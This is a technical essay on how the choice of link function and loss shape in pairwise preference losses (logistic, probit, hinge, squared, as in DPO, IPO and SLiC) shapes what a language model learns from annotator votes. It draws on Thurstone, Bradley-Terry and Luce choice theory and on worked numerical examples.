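# The choice of link function in pairwise preference losses

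## What a pairwise preference loss is made of

Developers train a chat assistant in stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. A later stage usually uses comparisons, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one an annotator preferred. A pairwise preference loss is the formula that turns each comparison into an adjustment of the model. Several such formulas are in use, and they differ mainly in how strongly a given comparison changes the model and whether that effect ever stops.

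*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. The annotator prefers the apology. The prompt, the two responses and the vote make up one preference pair. The pair doesn't record how much better the apology is, or how many annotators out of a hundred would agree. Any conclusion about the size of the gap has to come from other pairs and the assumptions in the loss.

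The annotator need not be a person. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), most of the popular datasets for this stage now consist of synthetic preferences. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the preferred responses from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a sibling with 0.6 billion, so the larger model's answer won by construction. Developers use the same losses on such data, even though the losses are based on a theory of human choice.

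### From votes to a reward model

The older way to use preference pairs begins with a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a numerical score for each response. For one preference pair, let z be the preferred response's score minus the other's. A link function F converts this difference into the probability that an annotator chooses the preferred response. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which is much older than language models and uses the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), as its link. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

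Maximum likelihood supplies the step from link to loss. The aim is to find the scores under which the recorded votes are as probable as possible. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of F(z) over all pairs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a maximisation into a minimisation, so each pair contributes

−log F(z).

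With the logistic link, the loss −log F(z) equals log(1 + exp(−z)). The Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ as its link, so its loss is −log Φ(z). The loss is 0.11 when the model gave the recorded vote a 90% chance, 0.69 when it gave 50%, and 2.30 when it gave 10%. F can be any function that increases with z and satisfies F(−z) = 1 − F(z), so that the two responses' chances of winning add up to one.

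The loss contains only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted votes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) depends on this property to avoid training a separate reward model.

### From the reward to the language model

Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, to write responses that score highly. Left to itself this goes wrong, since the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

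maximise (average reward) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, which is the language model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities differ more. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref.

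Optimising this normally takes reinforcement learning, with repeated sampling from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the objective above. For a reward r(y), the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

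Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one for that prompt. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign gives the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are equal, so the right-hand side is the solution.

Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

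Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it vanishes from the difference. That leaves

z = β [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. Each log-ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one response. Put this z into the logistic loss and the result is DPO, in which the language model's own probabilities do the work of the reward model. A method that trains the language model on preference pairs in this way, with no separate reward model, is a direct alignment method.

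The substitution does not depend on the logistic function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. If we replace the reward difference in any loss on reward differences with the difference above, the policy that minimises the new loss is the one that the KL-penalised objective would give for a reward minimising the original loss. A developer can therefore change the loss and keep the rest of DPO, although the theorem concerns exact minimisers and training may stop well short of them.

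### Three choices under one name

A new method, which papers tend to present as a single named package, usually combines three choices: which score to compare, which link or loss shape to apply to z, and which extra penalty, if any, to add. In DPO, the score is β times the log-ratio to the reference policy, and the shape is logistic. DPO adds no penalty because its score already includes the pull towards the reference policy.

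SLiC-HF, an early rival, differs on all three counts. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimise

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_ref).

The score is the log-probability of the response, with no reference policy. The shape is a hinge, which falls in a straight line as the gap in log-probabilities grows and stays at zero once the gap exceeds the margin δ. The last term is an ordinary supervised loss on a target text y_ref, and it keeps the model near its starting point. The margin acts as a scale, because dividing the hinge by δ gives max(0, 1 − z), where z is the gap divided by δ.

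The results show why it helps to keep the parts separate. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the output of a SLiC-HF model with 770 million parameters to that of a six-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, by 66% to 34%. How much the hinge contributed to this lead is unknown, because the score and the penalty differed too. The source of the training pairs also had a considerable effect. Zhao and colleagues had used a separate 11-billion-parameter model to rank the sampled summaries and choose the pairs. When a reward model of the same size chose them instead, with the loss unchanged, the lead shrank to 56% against 44% and was no longer statistically significant.

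Names also change meaning between papers. Tang and colleagues use "SLiC" for the hinge applied to DPO's score, without the supervised term. This makes the loss shapes easier to compare, but it is no longer the original method. The "odds-ratio" method introduced in *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) keeps the logistic link, although its name suggests a new one. It changes the score to the log-odds of a response's length-averaged likelihood. *RainbowPO* (2024) shows in its breakdown that ORPO also drops the reference policy and adds a supervised term.

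### Losses with no link behind them

The logistic loss has the form −log F(z), but the hinge loss does not. If it did, two responses with equal scores would each win with probability exp(−1), about 0.37, and roughly a quarter of the votes would go to neither. Rescaling the hinge loss or adding a constant does not fix this. The squared loss fails in the same way, so neither loss describes how annotators choose.

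Tang and colleagues treat each preference pair as a binary classification problem, where the task is to predict which of two responses won. The natural measure of success is the share of pairs ordered correctly, but it jumps when a pair goes from wrong to right at z = 0, and gradient-based training requires a slope. Machine learning researchers have used smoother substitutes for decades, and any of them can serve as a preference loss if it slopes downwards at z = 0, so that training widens the gap in the right direction. This approach doesn't require a Bradley-Terry assumption about the votes.

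The squared loss has a second derivation. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method that did not convert votes into Bradley-Terry scores at all. Their method, IPO, maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from the source of the dataset, minus τ times the KL divergence. The resulting loss includes each recorded pair twice, once in each order. In the order winner-loser the target for the difference in log-ratios is 1/τ, and in the reverse order it is 0. The two targets average out to

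τ (h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is the difference in log-ratios before any scaling. Setting β = 2τ and z = βh turns this into (z − 1)²/(2β). The constant in front does not move the minimum, so the squared loss can be written simply as (z − 1)², the form used from here on. A τ of 0.05 in the original corresponds to a β of 0.1.

The same work defines a wider family of objectives, ΨPO, in which a function Ψ acts on the probability of winning. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, applies Ψ to z instead, which makes Ψ another name for the loss shape. The two definitions differ, so formulas can't be carried directly from one to the other.

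The table lists the six shapes that Tang and colleagues compare, with z defined as above.

| Loss shape | Penalty as a function of z | Background in classification | Direct alignment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | logistic regression | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | support vector machines | SLiC |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | linear regression on the labels | IPO |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | the AdaBoost algorithm | none before 2024 |
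| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | a smooth relative of the hinge | none before 2024 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | boosting on data with outliers | none before 2024 |

Only the logistic row is −log F for a genuine link. The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues present the whole list as convex losses. A convex function that slopes downwards at some z must be at least as steep at every smaller z, but the Savage loss falls as z rises and levels off at 1 when z is very negative.

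### One pair, three losses

With the score fixed, the shape affects training through a single number per pair. Call it the gradient weight: minus the slope of the loss at z. By the chain rule, a training step on a direct alignment loss moves the model along

weight × β × (gradient of log π(y_w) − gradient of log π(y_l)).

The bracketed term is the same for every shape. A positive weight pushes the two scores apart, a zero weight leaves them unchanged, and a negative weight pulls them together.

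We can return to the student's email, with invented numbers and β = 0.1. The reference policy gives the apology a log-probability of −60 and the much shorter blunt reply −25. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and z = 0. After some training the policy gives −58 and −29. The log-ratios are now +2 and −4, so their difference is 6 and z = 0.6. Later the policy gives −50 and −45, so the difference is 30 and z = 3. Each cell below gives the loss, with the gradient weight in brackets.

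| Moment | z | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.69 (0.50) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (2.0) |
| Some training | 0.6 | 0.44 (0.35) | 0.40 (1) | 0.16 (0.8) |
| Much training | 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0 (0) | 4.00 (−4.0) |
| Much training, but the vote went to the blunt reply | −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 4.00 (1) | 16.00 (8.0) |

At z = 3, the logistic loss still widens the gap, though very gently, and would continue to do so indefinitely. The hinge loss has no further effect, and the squared loss narrows the gap because z has passed its target of 1. If a second annotator had voted for the blunt reply, the last row would also apply to that vote, and the squared loss would weight it more than eight times as heavily as the logistic loss.

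Even at z = 3, the policy is more likely to write the blunt reply than the apology, with log-probabilities of −45 and −50. The score measures change from the reference policy, so a pair can count as correctly ordered even if the rejected response is still more probable.

The scale β matters as much as the shape. The hinge and squared losses both have their turning point at z = 1, which is a log-ratio difference of 10 when β is 0.1 and of 100 when β is 0.01. Comparing two shapes at the same β can therefore amount to comparing two different distances from the reference policy. The raw loss values are also on different scales, so Lambert advises judging an IPO run by its accuracy and margins.

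Lambert also holds that the choice among direct alignment algorithms matters far less than the data and the initial model. That may well be right about complete algorithms. For the loss shape alone, we need to find out whether these shapes lead to different models and whether one of them fits human votes better than the others.

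## What each link function assumes about human choice

A link function assumes how often people will prefer one response to another, given how much better it is. The logistic and probit links come from research, done decades before language models, on how people choose between things like weights and handwriting samples, and each is based on a theory of choice. The squared loss implies a cruder theory as a by-product of its algebra, and the hinge loss implies none.

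### Noisy impressions

The probit link goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which the psychologist Louis Thurstone looked for a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. People contradict themselves when they compare the same two samples on several occasions. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that a person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

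Write the impression of response A as s_A + e_A, where s_A is its score and e_A a momentary error. A beats B when s_A + e_A is larger than s_B + e_B, which is the same as e_B − e_A being smaller than s_A − s_B. The link is therefore the cumulative distribution of the difference between two errors, and each assumption about the errors yields its own link. If they are normal and independent with the same standard deviation σ, their difference is normal with standard deviation √2 σ, so

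P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B)/(√2 σ)).

Measuring scores in units of √2 σ turns this into the probit link, Φ(z). It is the simplest of five cases in Thurstone's article, and Thurstone recommends it only for "rather coarse scaling". The general law allows impressions of some responses to vary more than others, and allows the two errors in a comparison to be correlated.

Thurstone justified the normal distribution by arguing that the scale doesn't exist until someone constructs it, so we may space it in whatever way makes the impressions of a sample normal. Adams and Messick, in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, quote a critic who compared the normality assumption to "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". This criticism seems only half right, because the spacing that makes one sample's impressions normal also has to work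 for every other sample, and votes can show that it doesn't. Thurstone reported that a scale built on rectangular distributions led to gross discrepancies with experimental data.

The theory needs no correct answer to compare the votes with. A companion article, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, makes this explicit by describing the proportions in the law as proportions of similar judgements. The theory can therefore be applied to a quality like helpfulness. Extending it from one person to many is less secure. Thurstone's law describes a single observer who judges each pair many times, while a preference dataset usually pools annotators who see a pair once. Thurstone accepted applying the law to a group as long as the group wasn't split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a sample. A pool in which half the annotators like long answers and half dislike them fails that condition.

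### Odds that ignore the other options

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s. Each option has a positive strength v, and

P(A beats B) = v_A/(v_A + v_B).

Setting v = exp(s) turns this into the logistic function of s_A − s_B. The odds of A against B are simply v_A/v_B.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce justified the formula with his choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. If people choose the polite apology over the blunt reply three times out of four, the odds must remain three to one when a third reply is added. Luce proved that choice probabilities obey the axiom exactly when every option has a strength and its chance of being chosen is its strength divided by the total strength of the available options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point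 out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that anyone who fits a logistic regression to choice data implicitly adopts this rule.

The standard objection concerns near-copies. Suppose the third reply is the same apology with one comma moved. The strengths are now 3, 1 and 3, so the blunt reply's share falls from 25% to 14%. But a second apology gives a student who prefers the blunt reply no reason to switch, so a share near 25% seems more believable.

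This objection is weaker for pairwise losses, because the annotator never chooses among three responses. On pairs alone, the axiom requires only that the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, and a logistic loss needs nothing more. By contrast, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proves that any choice rule over three or more options that obeys the full axiom must be logistic on pairs.

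### Does the logistic link require Gumbel errors?

The logistic link also follows from noisy impressions if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, P(e < x) = exp(−exp(−x)), which is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. A Gumbel error equals −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with rate 1. With v = exp(s), the impression s + e becomes log(v/Y), so the option with the largest impression is the one with the smallest Y/v. Y/v is also an exponential waiting time, with rate v. The chance that A has the shortest waiting time is A's rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula for sets of any size.

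For choices between pairs, the logistic link assumes only that the difference between two errors is logistic. Gumbel errors meet this condition, but Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that others do too, including Gumbel errors with the sign reversed and a distribution whose formula fills a page. Luce's axiom singles out the Gumbel distribution only when people choose from triples as well as pairs, and only among errors that are independent and identically distributed. If the errors may depend on each other, no choice data can identify them. Yellott suspected that triples would identify the error distribution in every model with independent, identically distributed errors, but later found a counterexample, which does not affect the Gumbel result.

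Pairwise choices that follow the probit link imply normal errors, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that two independent errors can have a normal difference only if both are normal. The logistic link does not require Gumbel errors in the same way, so arguing that human errors are not Gumbel-shaped does not count against a logistic loss trained on pairs.

Yellott also offers a more intuitive reason to prefer Gumbel errors. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models with independent errors from one distribution, only the Gumbel model guarantees this for every k. With k cups of each drink, the choice depends on the largest of k errors for that drink, and the largest of k Gumbel errors is again a Gumbel error, shifted up by log k. The shift is the same for all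 three drinks, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. This principle is weaker than Luce's axiom, since it covers only the case where every option is multiplied equally, but it leads to the same model.

### What votes must look like for any link to exist

All these models have the form P(A beats B) = F(s_A − s_B). In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu found conditions under which scores of this kind exist, without specifying F. Davidson and Marschak set them out in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). The central one is the quadruple condition, which requires that if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A beats C at least as often as B beats D. If a larger score difference always means a larger vote share, the premise implies that s_A − s_B ≥ s_C − s_D. Rearranging gives s_A − s_C ≥ s_B − s_D, which is equivalent to the conclusion.

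Debreu's other conditions rule out gaps in the choice probabilities. If some option beats A with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.8, then options must exist for all the probabilities in between. The probability that A beats C must also vary continuously with the probabilities for A against B and B against C. Under these conditions, the scores exist and are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The votes therefore determine how large one score difference is relative to another, even without an assumed link. With enough responses and votes, the link itself can be measured.

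Cousins and colleagues reach the same form by a similar route, but warn that writing votes as a function of a difference means little unless the function is increasing. For example, the numbers 0, 1 and 3 can serve merely as labels for rock, paper and scissors. The three differences are 1, 2 and 3. Because they are distinct, a function with the values 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 at those points can reproduce a game in which rock usually loses to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock.

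Choices that people always make the same way cause a separate difficulty. As Davidson and Marschak observe, people always prefer six cents to five and always prefer 500 dollars to nothing. Both vote shares are 100%, so a rule that computes score differences from vote shares would make the two differences equal, which is absurd. Their theory excludes such choices, but preference datasets can contain them. In the Olmo 3 data, the larger model's answer wins by construction, so its share is 100% for every pair, and neither the logistic nor the probit link assigns a finite z to a share of 100%.

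### The models implied by squared and hinge losses

The squared loss (z − 1)² is not the negative logarithm of any link, but its minimum still depends on the vote share. Suppose A gets a share p of the votes against B. Votes for A contribute (z − 1)² each and votes for B contribute (−z − 1)², so the average loss is

p(z − 1)² + (1 − p)(z + 1)².

Its slope, 2z + 2 − 4p, is zero at z = 2p − 1. Solving for p gives

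P(A beats B) = 1/2 + z/2.

This is a linear link. A z of 0.2 means 60% of the votes, and a z of 1 means all of them. Above 1, the formula gives impossible vote shares, such as 200% for the z = 3 in the email example.

Cutting the line off at 0 and 1 gives a valid model, in which the difference between the two errors is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, but Thurstone's account can't produce it. When two errors are independent and have the same distribution, the Fourier transform of the distribution of their difference is a squared magnitude, so it can't be negative. The transform of the uniform distribution, sin(t)/t, is negative for some values of t. The linear link is best understood as an approximation for votes that aren't too lopsided.

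For the hinge loss the same calculation gives a different kind of answer. Between z = −1 and z = 1 the average loss is

p(1 − z) + (1 − p)(1 + z) = 1 + (1 − 2p)z.

If the share p of people who prefer the first response is above one half, the expected hinge loss falls steadily until the score difference z reaches 1, then rises unless p is exactly 1. The best z is therefore 1 whether the share is 51% or 99%. At exactly 50%, every z from −1 to 1 is equally good. Since very different shares lead to the same score difference, no formula can convert the difference back into a share, and it indicates only which response the majority prefers.

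Cousins and colleagues modelled people's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They used the logistic link with a likelihood loss to predict probabilities, and a hinge loss to predict only the decision. Both versions predicted 90% of held-out choices correctly in one study, and in the other they predicted 90% and 89% correctly, respectively. Accuracy depends only on the sign of z, so it is a poor way to distinguish between links.

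### The triple test

Different links can give different predictions with as few as three responses. Suppose we know how often A beats B and how often B beats C. A link converts each share into a score difference, we add the differences, and the link converts the sum into a prediction for A against C. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this prediction. Yellott proves that this rule captures everything a link implies about pairs, and that two links allow the same vote shares exactly when they differ only in the scale of the scores.

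The table adds a fourth link, the Laplace, which belongs to a theory Richard Dawkins published in 1969. Each option has a threshold, and the chooser's excitation varies from moment to moment. If it clears only one threshold, the chooser takes that option, and if it clears both, the chooser picks at random. If it clears neither, the process starts again.

| Link | How the two results combine | A beats C if both shares are 60% | 80% | 90% |
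|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | C's chance is twice the product of the two losing chances | 68.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Logistic | odds multiply | 69.2% | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| Probit | normal quantiles add | 69.4% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| Linear | margins above 50% add | 70.0% | 110% | 130% |

If people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the logistic link multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and predicts that they choose A over C 69.2% of the time. The probit link adds the z-scores, 0.253 + 0.253 = 0.506, and predicts Φ(0.506), or 69.4%. If both shares are 80%, the odds are 4 each, their product is 16, and the logistic link predicts 94.1%.

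The links give nearly the same predictions near 50%. In the 60% column, it would take about 375,000 votes on A against C for the gap between the logistic and probit predictions to reach twice its standard error, even if the other two shares were known exactly. In the 80% column, it would take about 1,400. The links differ more in how often they predict upsets. In the last column, C wins 12 times in a thousand under the logistic link, 5 times under the probit and 20 under the Laplace. A preference dataset with one vote per pair can't show such differences directly, so any test has to pool many pairs and rely on a model of the scores.

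### Wrong link or wrong score

The links all assume that each response has one score, that the order in which the annotator reads the two responses makes no difference, and that there are no ties. Thurstone's law covers only experiments without an "equal" option, and Davidson and Marschak forced their subjects to choose. Nobody refused, so they left open whether a refusal should count against the subject or against the hypothesis. An annotator who sees no difference has to guess, so a 50% share can mean either that annotators are generally indifferent or that they are evenly split.

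With any increasing link, the shared form also implies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. The weak version says that if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C more than half the time. The strong version says that A must then beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Davidson and Marschak show that, for three options, the strong version is also sufficient for scores to exist, apart from some borderline cases with equal shares. A single triple can therefore be inconsistent with the logistic link but consistent with another. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 95.4% of the time, the shares fit the probit link but not the logistic one, so the model can be repaired by changing the link while still assuming that each option has a score.

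Sometimes a single score can describe each item's quality even though no function of score differences gives the choice probabilities. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, whose impressions become more variable from A to C. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, but the quality gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, because more variable impressions make a gap harder to notice. These assumptions imply that C should beat A 84.5% of the time, whereas the plain probit link predicts 86.6%.

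A more extreme case breaks strong transitivity. Let A and B have scores of 1 and 0 with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and let C be a long technical answer that annotators find hard to judge, with a score of −0.5 and an error of standard deviation 4. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. No increasing function of a score difference can produce these win rates. One score per response still describes quality correctly if the model also includes a noise level for each response.

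Assigning each response a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. Any increasing link that gives equal scores a 50% chance then requires s_A > s_B, s_B > s_C and s_C > s_A, which is impossible.

Pooled votes can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If three equally large groups rank the responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, the pooled votes favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. Thurstone warned about split groups like this. On these votes, the logistic and squared losses both reach their minimum when all three scores are equal, which predicts a 50% win rate where the actual split is 67 to 33. The same happens with IPO, although it was designed to avoid Bradley-Terry scores, because the trained policy still assigns one log-ratio to each response. Separate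 scores for each group would represent these annotators without error, and so would a model that scores pairs instead of single responses.

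## What each loss recovers from the same votes

Suppose many annotators vote on the same two responses and a share η of them prefers the first. Training then moves the score difference z towards the value with the lowest average penalty. Votes for the first response push z up with gradient weight w(z), and votes for the second push it down with weight w(−z). At the minimum the pushes balance:

η w(z) = (1 − η) w(−z).

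For the logistic loss, w(−z)/w(z) equals exp(z), so the two sides balance when exp(z) = η/(1 − η), and the best z is the log-odds of η. For the exponential loss, the ratio is exp(2z), so the best z is half the log-odds. As found earlier, the best z for the squared loss is 2η − 1, and for the hinge loss it is 1 when η > 1/2 and −1 when η < 1/2.

| Loss shape | Best z | η = 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
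|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | log-odds of η | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 4.60 | infinite |
| −log Φ(z) (probit link) | normal quantile of η | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.64 | 2.33 | infinite |
| Exponential | half the log-odds | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.47 | 2.30 | infinite |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2η − 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 | any z ≥ 1 |
| Hinge | winner's sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any z ≥ 1 |

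The exponential row is half the logistic row throughout, so halving β under the exponential loss removes the difference. No choice of β makes the squared loss match the logistic loss. Between a 60% and a 99% majority, the best z grows elevenfold under the logistic loss, fivefold under the squared loss and not at all under the hinge. In a direct alignment method with β = 0.1, the best log-ratio difference for a 99% majority is 46 under the logistic loss and 9.8 under the squared loss. The odds of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, therefore rise by a factor of about 10²⁰ under the logistic loss and 18,000 under the squared loss. The infinite entries are the source of runaway training on unanimous votes, which the next section covers.

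For every row except the hinge's, anyone who knows the loss can work out the vote share from z. A z of 0.60 under the squared loss and a z of 1.39 under the logistic loss both mean an 80% share. Statisticians call a loss proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty. Both −log q and (1 − q)² are proper, where q is the probability stated for the outcome that occurred. Preference losses add a link, which turns z into q. The squared loss is 4(1 − q)² with the linear link q = (1 + z)/2, and the Savage loss is (1 − q)² with the logistic link.

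### Rewarding log-odds or win rates

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare the logistic and squared losses through their ΨPO objective:

maximise (average of Ψ(P(y beats y′))) − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

The response y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from μ, the distribution that generated the dataset's responses. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The solution has the same form as DPO's reweighted reference policy, with τ replacing β and g(y) replacing the reward, where g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over y′.

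When Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same solution as DPO, because the log-odds of y against y′ are r(y) − r(y′) and averaging over y′ only subtracts a constant from r(y). With this Ψ, the effect of a one-point gain in win probability depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04. A response that wins half the time would have to win 67% of the time to match the first gain.

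IPO takes Ψ to be the identity, so each percentage point counts the same and g(y) is simply the average win rate of y against μ. For h, the difference in log-ratios, the solution above requires

h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ

for every pair, which suggests fitting h to the right-hand side by least squares. The difficulty is that one vote on one pair doesn't reveal either response's average win rate.

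Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the single vote can replace g(y) − g(y′) in the least-squares problem. Let I be 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise, and write h as a(y) − a(y′), where a is a response's log-ratio. When we expand the squares, the only term involving h that differs is the average of h × I in one version and of h × (g(y) − g(y′)) in the other. Averaging over opponents turns I into g(y) in the terms with a(y), and into 1 − g(y′) in the terms with a(y′). Both averages then equal the mean of a(y) × (2g(y) − 1), so the two problems have the same solution. This assumes that y and y′ are independent draws from the same μ, which isn't true of pairs that match a large model's answer with a small model's, as in the Olmo 3 data.

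### When no set of scores fits every pair

DPO is equivalent to the log-odds objective only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the model fails, DPO still has a minimiser, but the minimiser does not maximise average log-odds.

To see what it does instead, suppose annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, the votes are plentiful, and the model can give each response any score. Let P_ij be the share of votes for response i against response j. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the score s_i is proportional to

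Σ_j [F(s_i − s_j) − P_ij],

where F is the logistic function. At the minimum this is zero, so each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Zermelo's old algorithm for fitting the model, which *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) sets out, adjusts the strengths repeatedly until they satisfy this condition.

The logistic loss ranks responses by average win rate. If each response is also compared with itself, counting as half a win on both sides, its predicted wins are the same increasing function of its score for every response, so a higher score always goes with more observed wins. This step works for any strictly increasing link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), which does not specify the link in advance, warns that the step can fail if the fitted link has flat stretches.

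For the squared loss, the same calculation gives s_i = 2 × (average win rate of i) − 1, up to a shared constant. The two losses therefore produce the same ranking but with different gaps between scores.

In voting theory, ranking by average win rate is called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for the logistic loss and uses it to study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a vote but isn't in the model's input, such as who cast it. In one of its examples, 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has by far the highest average value and beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B ranks first because it beats C 90% of the time, which raises its average win rate to 0.60, compared with 0.57 for A.

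No other loss shape can fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe two populations that split evenly between A and B. In the first, half the people put B three points above A and the other half put it one point below. In the second, half put B one point above A and the other half put it three points below. B has the higher average value in the first population and A has the higher average in the second, but the votes are identical.

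Their experiment shows a similar averaging. They trained separate reward models on a dataset's helpfulness votes, its harmlessness votes, and both together, then tested them on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness votes and 25% for the model trained on both.

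### A reported disagreement between DPO and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which DPO and IPO seem to rank different responses first. They ran both losses on four responses with a uniform reference policy, and report that at τ = 0.1 DPO picked y1 and IPO picked y4. They attribute DPO's choice to y1's 99% win rate against y2. The first four columns of the table give the example's preference probabilities. The other columns give each response's average win rate, counting its comparison with itself as half a win, and its exact score under each loss when all pairs are sampled equally often.

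| Response | beats y1 | beats y2 | beats y3 | beats y4 | Average win rate | Logistic score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.498 | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.378 | −0.54 | −0.245 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 | −0.28 | −0.125 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.688 | 0.83 | 0.375 |

Both losses rank y4 first by a wide margin. At β = 0.1, the exact DPO policy would choose y4 more than 99.9% of the time. y1's near-certain win over y2 adds 0.99 of a win to its total, hardly more than a 90% win rate would add.

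With these numbers, the proposed explanation also fails for the log-odds objective, because the average log-odds are higher for y4 (0.82) than for y1 (0.60). If y1 beat y2 more than 99.6% of the time, the average log-odds would be higher for y1, but DPO's minimiser would still rank y4 above y1. So the example does not show that the logistic and squared losses produce different winners. The reported difference must have another cause, perhaps a small or uneven sample of votes, or training that stopped before the minimum.

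### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

Equal sampling is a strong assumption, because a language model generating the responses will produce some far more often than others. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from a distribution μ. The squared loss then ranks responses by their win rate against an opponent drawn from μ. The logistic loss still balances predicted and observed wins, now weighted by μ, so it produces the same ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves this for DPO. Under both losses, the ranking applies to how much each response's probability changes relative to the reference policy, not to its final probability.

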